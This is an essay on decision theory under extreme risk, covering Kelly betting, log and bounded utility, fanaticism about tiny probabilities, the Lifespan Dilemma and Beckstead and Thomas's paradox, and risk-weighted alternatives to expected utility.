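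f = p − (1 − p)/b

of your money. This is the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of your wealth, p · ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f). It also gives the fastest long-run growth.

A LessWrong post, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, applies the rule to an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. Here b is 1, so a Kelly bettor stakes 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% each time. Someone who stakes everything each time has a 0.6% chance of still having money after ten rounds. For a bettor who starts with $100, the two strategies compare as follows.

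| Stake each round | Chance of having money after ten rounds | Median wealth | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.6% | $0 | $619 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 100% | $122 | $148 |

Most people would prefer the Kelly strategy, but staking everything has the higher expected wealth. If the bettor's utility is proportional to money, planning over many rounds doesn't change the best bet. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* explains that because the rounds are independent, maximizing expected wealth in every round also maximizes it at the end. Commenters under the Kelly betting post defended someone who bets this way. Such a bettor knows that bankruptcy is almost certain, but thinks the rare enormous win makes up for it. Telling them that the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer won't persuade them, because they are trying to maximize expected wealth.

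Foresight does make a difference if winnings are capped. The same commenters discussed a version with 300 rounds and a starting sum of $25. Without a cap, staking everything each round gives an expected wealth of about $10^25, though the chance of ending with any money is about 3 in 10^67. A $250 cap makes an expected-money maximizer cautious, even without logarithmic utility. The strategy with the highest expected wealth then starts by staking only about $2, less than half the $5 that the Kelly criterion recommends. It yields $246.61 on average, compared with $238.04 for Kelly betting.

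The commenter's objection does answer parts of Goetz's essay. A civilisation spread over several planets doesn't risk everything at once, provided that a disaster on one planet can't reach the others. Foresight can also reveal better options than taking a risk now or refusing it for ever. Imagine that an experiment would make the next million years 1% better but carries a one-in-a-million risk of ending life. Running it now looks far better than never running it. But if waiting ten years would halve the risk, a maximizer that looks ahead will wait, because the delay loses the equivalent of about 0.1 years of present life and saves about 0.5 years on average.

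Kelly betting doesn't help with the card game. If the player could stake part of a life, the Kelly criterion would recommend staking two-thirds of it, since there are five stars to every skull. But Omega only lets the player stake all of it or nothing. The prize is also already in units of utility, so we can't make the player more cautious by taking its logarithm. Omega would offer whatever it takes to double the result.

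### Why log utility refuses, and when it doesn't

A bettor who maximizes expected log wealth refuses any gamble that might leave them with nothing, whatever the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The commenter in the card game got the same protection by giving death a utility of minus infinity, and both approaches have the same drawback. Even staying at home carries some risk of death, so unless the agent rounds tiny risks down to zero, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

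If the worst outcome has a finite utility instead, even a log maximizer will accept a series of bets that almost surely ends badly. A writer on LessWrong demonstrated this with an agent called Logan, whose utility is the natural logarithm of his money in pence. Logan can't split a penny, so he always keeps at least one, which has a utility of 0. He starts with £1 and is offered a bet of 99 pence against £20.55, with a 60% chance of winning. Keeping his pound has a utility of ln 100 = 4.6052. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.6 × ln 2,155 = 4.6053, so he accepts. If he wins, he is offered a bet of all but a penny of his money against £3,573.85, and similar offers follow until he loses.

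Logan has to bet nearly everything or nothing here, whereas a Kelly bettor normally chooses the stake. The writer suspected that the trick would also work if Logan could choose, but didn't find a suitable set of bets. One simple set lets Logan pick any number k, then multiplies his money by k if he wins and divides it by k if he loses. With a 60% chance of winning, his expected utility rises by 0.6 ln k − 0.4 ln k = 0.2 ln k. A larger k is always better, so he picks the largest one he can, which leaves him with a penny if he loses.

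This is the Devil's wager again, since Logan's utility has a lowest value of 0 and no upper bound. The example doesn't show that a log maximizer will risk its last penny. No real casino could offer these bets either, since in the version where Logan chooses k, he would have 10^64 pence after five wins. But Omega can give any prize, so a log maximizer without an infinitely bad outcome is no safer from Omega than anyone else whose utility has no upper bound.

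### Planning for unlikely luck

Economists argued about Kelly's rule long before LessWrong existed. The rule relies on the fact that, over enough bets, the share of wins and losses will almost certainly be close to what the odds predict. Paul Samuelson objected in the 1970s that most expected-utility maximizers shouldn't plan for the typical result, because very rare results can matter more to them.

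In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson (not Paul) and Steiner (2026) work out which results matter when an investor chooses a strategy at the start and chance then multiplies wealth by some factor in every period. As the horizon grows, the best choice comes to depend on only one or two possible mixtures of good and bad periods. In general, the investor will almost certainly never see these mixtures.

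The 60/40 bet shows how this happens. Someone who stakes 20% of their money in each of 1,000 rounds will typically win about 600 times. But about half of their expected wealth comes from outcomes with at least 692 wins, which have a combined probability of about one in a billion.

Log utility is the exception, because it leads an investor to plan for the typical mixture. According to Eden and colleagues, investors who are somewhat less cautious than a log-utility investor plan for improbable good luck, while more cautious ones plan for improbable bad luck. Their results also hold for bounded utility functions, so a ceiling on utility doesn't stop very unlikely events from determining what an agent does. Eden and colleagues suggest that expected utility theory may not be plausible over very long horizons, and leave open whether it is rational to follow it there. Goetz's doubt about maximizing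 expected utility therefore applies to ordinary compounding investments as well as to games with Omega.

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) propose giving up expected utility and ranking gambles by how fast one person's wealth grows over time. In their example, a fair coin toss raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average over the two outcomes is a 5% gain, but someone who keeps playing will almost surely lose about 5% per toss in the long run.

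For wealth that compounds, this rule leads to the same choices as log utility. Peters and Gell-Mann use it to reject an argument for bounded utility by the mathematician Karl Menger, who showed that even log utility gives a lottery an infinite expectation if its prizes grow fast enough. They reply that a log maximizer still won't pay a price that could lead to bankruptcy. That is true, but it would pay any price that left it with a penny. They also say that they did not develop their method for cases like a one-off bet after which the player dies. If we applied it to Omega's cards anyway, it would rule out every draw, because one skull multiplies everything by zero, and it would also rule out going outdoors, which carries some risk of death.

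## How the card game relates to fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Goetz only raised the possibility that maximizing expected utility is a mistake. Philosophers have since examined a closely related problem, which many of them call fanaticism. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2022) defines it roughly as the view that for any sure good v, however large, and any probability ε above zero, however small, there is some finite good V large enough that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than having v for certain.

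An agent that maximizes expected utility is fanatical exactly when its utility has no ceiling. Without one, some prize has a utility greater than v/ε, where v is now the utility of the sure good, so an ε chance of that prize beats the sure good. If there is a ceiling M, an ε chance of any prize is worth at most εM, so the agent keeps any sure good worth more than that. The same condition determines whether Omega can keep doubling an agent's utility and whether van der Rijt's Devil can keep tempting it.

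A plan to draw 100 cards looks like a fanatical gamble if you treat it as a single lottery. You give up your present life for a 0.0027% chance of survival, with an average utility if you survive of about 1.5 × 10^19 times what it is now. But each draw carries a 10% risk of death and a 50% chance of doubling your utility, and neither probability is tiny. Someone can therefore find fanaticism absurd and still see nothing wrong with drawing the next card.

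### The Lifespan Dilemma

*The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009), published the same year as Goetz's essay, describes a series of bargains with much smaller steps. You start with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, Omega's salesman will raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply your chance of getting it by 99.9999%, reducing it to 79.99992%. The next offer is free, and again turns the lifespan into ten to the power of itself and takes another millionth of your remaining chance.

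After about 2.3 billion of these trades, your chance of living past the hour is 1 in 10^1000. The lifespan on offer is now a tower of more than two billion tens, each the exponent of the one below. The salesman then offers to take you back to your original 80% chance for another penny, and you gladly pay, having now spent two pennies to end up where you began.

Even if your utility is only the base-10 logarithm of your lifespan, the first trade raises it from ten billion to 10^(ten billion). Refusing the next offer is hard too. The salesman then proposes a far larger increase that lowers your chance of survival by only one part in ten billion, and it would be odd to turn that down after accepting worse bargains. He points out that to avoid the end of the path "you've got to refuse some particular step along the way." Yudkowsky, who had readily accepted a 99.9% chance of death for the healing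 of reality, admitted that this dilemma confused him.

In the post, Yudkowsky credited the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who had pointed out that anyone with unbounded utility in lifespan would trade an 80% chance of a very long life for a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky added the path of small steps leading to that trade. He didn't mention Goetz or say where Wei Dai had made the argument. Wei Dai had asked a similar question about extra years of life in a comment on Goetz's essay, but this doesn't establish that the dilemma came from that comment.

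### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

The best-known academic version is in Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

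Wilkinson traces the argument to Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. The argument closely resembles the Lifespan Dilemma, but that alone doesn't show that the philosophers took it from LessWrong. The three games differ mainly in how risky each step is.

| Game | Chance of surviving one step | What a win does | Steps until survival is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goetz's cards | 90% | Doubles utility (on half of all draws) | 132 |
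| Deathbed trades | 99.9% | Multiplies lifespan by 10 | 13,809 |
| Lifespan Dilemma | 99.9999% | Raises 10 to the power of the lifespan | About 13.6 million |

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how good uncertain prospects are must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. It may be timid, which means that sometimes no increase in the size of a good outcome can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may be intransitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough prize can always justify a small loss of probability. Enough of these trades lead from a sure thing to a gamble whose chance of winning is as close to zero as you like. If the theory is also transitive, that gamble is better than the sure thing.

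Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, calls this case "Devil at Your Deathbed" and names its two premises Anti-Timidity and Transitivity. Anti-Timidity is the claim that a large enough increase in the payoff can compensate for any tiny decrease in its probability. Kosonen also points out that the early trades are good, since someone who stopped after ten of them would have a 99% chance of ten billion happy years.

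The replies to Goetz differ in which premise, if any, they reject. Bounded utility violates Anti-Timidity, because near the ceiling no prize is worth even a slight extra risk. Log utility with death at minus infinity violates it too. Nesov kept both premises and accepted the conclusion. The commenter who wanted to stake only part of a life rejected neither premise. One reader of the Lifespan Dilemma advised refusing some arbitrary step. That reader is rejecting Anti-Timidity if they prefer not to take the step, or Transitivity if they prefer each ticket to the one before but still think the last is worse than the first.

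Timidity also has drawbacks. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a fair coin gives you ten billion years of happy life if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. You can raise the prize for heads to 10^80 years by accepting one more second of misery for tails. An agent with bounded utility can refuse if ten billion years already brings it extremely close to its ceiling, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

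Another of their examples concerns a raffle that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Suppose we change it so that a winning ticket nearly always saves 10,000 lives, but in one win out of a hundred saves only 999. That seems a clear improvement. We can repeat this kind of change, each time multiplying the usual number by ten and taking one life from the rare bad case. After a thousand changes, the raffle saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. Anyone who accepts every change has accepted a slightly lower chance of a good outcome in exchange for a bigger one. A timid theory forbids such an exchange at some point. I find this the most persuasive argument for Anti-Timidity, because no single change reduces the chance of saving a large number of people until very near the end.

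### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other will fund research that has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Most people would choose the first. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. This is a fair reason to distrust our first reaction to tiny probabilities. It is a weaker reason to distrust reactions to Goetz's card game, because his readers only had to understand a 10% risk of death and what happens when you keep taking it.

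Wilkinson's case for fanaticism doesn't assume that we should maximize expected value. One argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two lotteries by the same positive number shouldn't change which is better. Bounded utility breaks this principle. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − 1/(1 + x), the function from the discussion of Goetz's game, where x is value. The agent will give up a sure value of 0.01 for a 10% chance of 1, since the gamble has an expected utility of 0.05 and the sure value only 0.0099. Multiply everything by 100, and the same agent won't give up a sure value of 1 for a 10% chance of 100, since the sure value now has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble an expected utility of only 0.099.

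A theory could keep Scale Independence and still reject fanaticism, but only by being absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. There would have to be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower one was better than the most trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson thinks that accepting this sensitivity and giving up Scale Independence are both worse than fanaticism. A defender of bounded utility can fairly answer that Scale Independence assumes too much. Even if the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first, it doesn't follow that we should take the same risks with a thousand lives as with one.

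Wilkinson's strongest arguments concern things we can't affect. Kosonen's simplified version works like this with round numbers. You can create one happy life for certain, or take a 1% chance of creating 101. A distant planet has a 1% chance of containing no happy lives, and a 0.99% chance of containing each number from 1 to 100. It has none exactly when your gamble would pay off. The total number of lives is then distributed as follows.

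| Total happy lives | If you play safe | If you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble moves a 0.01% probability from a total of one life to a total of 101, so it is clearly better overall. By Stochastic Dominance, an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If the distant planet shouldn't influence your choice, the gamble must also be better when you consider it alone. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of a million and one lives, and for any smaller probability.

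Wilkinson replaces the planet with ancient Egypt and uses a different distribution. He concludes that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on what they believe about the distant past. He then imagines that you could remove your uncertainty by spending years studying the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Whatever you found, you would conclude that the gamble was no better than the safe option. Yet before doing the research you would have to say that the gamble was better, which Wilkinson finds deeply irrational.

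But fanatics have the same trouble, which I think is the most serious objection to Wilkinson's case. Suppose the earlier lottery creates 2^n happy lives with probability 1/2^n. For a fanatic, the chance to play is better than any finite number of lives. An improved game that always creates one extra life is better still, by Stochastic Dominance. But whatever number it produces will be finite, so once you know the result you will wish you had the original game instead. Kosonen, drawing on work by Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, shows how to exploit this. You hold the improved game and know that after seeing its result you would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh play of the original. You will therefore pay $50 now to prevent yourself from swapping, although you could have kept the game for nothing by declining every offer.

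Kosonen leaves open whether problems with infinitely many possible outcomes are relevant to choices with finitely many, such as a plan to draw a hundred cards. Even so, if fanatics would also make choices that they know they would regret whatever they learned, Wilkinson can't use the Indus Valley argument to show that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

Christian Tarsney has explored a position between these two, on which Stochastic Dominance is the only requirement on how we rank gambles. We may then refuse a long shot unless it dominates the alternative. But we are uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, and if that uncertainty is large enough, an option with higher expected value will dominate. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that the uncertainty is often large enough for chances of one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. For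 one family of distributions, it is large enough if its spread is at least the value of the sure good divided by the probability of the prize. To justify staking one civilisation on a one-in-a-million chance this way, we would need uncertainty on the scale of a million civilisations. So whether the view permits people to refuse Omega's long plans depends on what they believe about other galaxies.

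### Drawing opposite conclusions

Goetz and Wilkinson agree that expected-value reasoning leads to extreme gambles. Goetz took this as evidence against the rule. Wilkinson thinks we have to accept such gambles anyway, and therefore finds expected value theory "all the more plausible given that it implies Fanaticism." If Wilkinson's arguments work, then to avoid these gambles Goetz would have to reject not only expected utility but also one of the weaker principles, such as Anti-Timidity.

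In a 2022 interview for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of the card game to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen's version offers a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried was willing to play as long as the two Earths couldn't interact. If they could, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, so creating it wouldn't double the total value. Cowen asked whether playing double or nothing repeatedly would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

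Cowen's odds are much worse than Omega's. Each round raises expected value by only 2%, so ten rounds raise it by 22% and leave a 0.12% chance that anything survives. The gamble also puts everyone at risk. Defenders of maximizing sometimes say that long shots do well on average if enough people take them, and Wilkinson makes a similar point about many agents making separate decisions. That is reasonable for charities, where one failure leaves the others free to try, but it doesn't help when the first loss ends the game for everybody, unless other worlds are playing independently.

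*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, recommends setting decision theory aside when values are huge. It treats the theory as an optional tool, so we can sometimes choose to violate it without being irrational. This conclusion is milder than Goetz's, since a tool that fails in extreme cases may work well elsewhere. But the card game starts with an ordinary gamble and becomes extreme gradually, so we would still need a way to decide when to stop using the theory.

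### Ignoring small chances

One proposal for when to stop is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in a million. All three kinds of card are far more likely than that, so a maximizer with this rule still accepts each single draw. But if Omega offers 132 draws as one package, the chance of survival is 0.9^132, or about 0.9 in a million. The maximizer then treats death as certain and rejects the package, even though it would accept the same 132 draws one at a time.

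Choosing a plan at the start doesn't entirely solve this. A player who survives 100 planned draws can plan another 100, because the earlier risk is past and the chance of surviving the next 100 is again above the threshold. To stop, the player has to count risks already survived or be able to commit in advance, as Eve needed to do with her apple.

The rule also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas object that we can divide any outcome into more specific ones until each falls below the threshold. In the card game this happens at about 107 draws. The chance of surviving is still 13 in a million, but the chance of ending up with any particular number of stars is below one in a million. If we count each number as a separate outcome, the rule has us ignore every outcome in which we survive.

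Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids the problem with descriptions, but it is still extremely timid. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold counts as no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

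Ignoring small chances could worsen the problem Goetz's essay raised, because the threats he worried about were themselves small chances of catastrophe. If a new experiment had a one-in-two-million risk of destroying all life, a rule of ignoring chances that small would allow it for any benefit at all. After about 1.4 million such experiments, life would have only an even chance of surviving. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would at least weigh each risk against the benefit.

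### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Another option is to be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent's attitude to risk changes the weight given to probabilities. We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p. If r(p) = p², improvements that aren't certain count for less than they do in expected utility theory.

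Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that a risk-averse rule of this kind can favour ending humanity sooner, to avoid the risk of a long future full of misery. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future has a 70% chance of being good, with a utility of 100, and a 30% chance of being equally bad, with a utility of −100. Extinction has a utility of 0. The expected utility of survival is 40, so a maximizer prefers it. But with r(p) = p², the value of survival is −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction.

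One reply to Pettigrew is that we could try to improve the future instead of ending it. If we could raise the chance of a good future from 70% to 75%, survival would be worth 12.5 under the same rule, which would make it better than extinction. The result also depends heavily on guesses about how likely and how bad a miserable future is. And many people would say that killing everyone is wrong even if a calculation favours it. These replies limit when the rule would recommend extinction, but Pettigrew is right that abandoning expected utility theory doesn't by itself protect life.

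Buchak's theory doesn't necessarily stop anyone from drawing cards either. With r(p) = p², a single draw from a utility of 1 is worth 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, so the cautious player still takes it. With r(p) = p³, the draw is worth only 0.85, and the player refuses. But Omega can then offer to quadruple utility instead of doubling it, which raises the draw's value to 1.10. Beckstead and Thomas show that whenever r(p) is above zero and utility has no ceiling, some prize is large enough to outweigh the caution.
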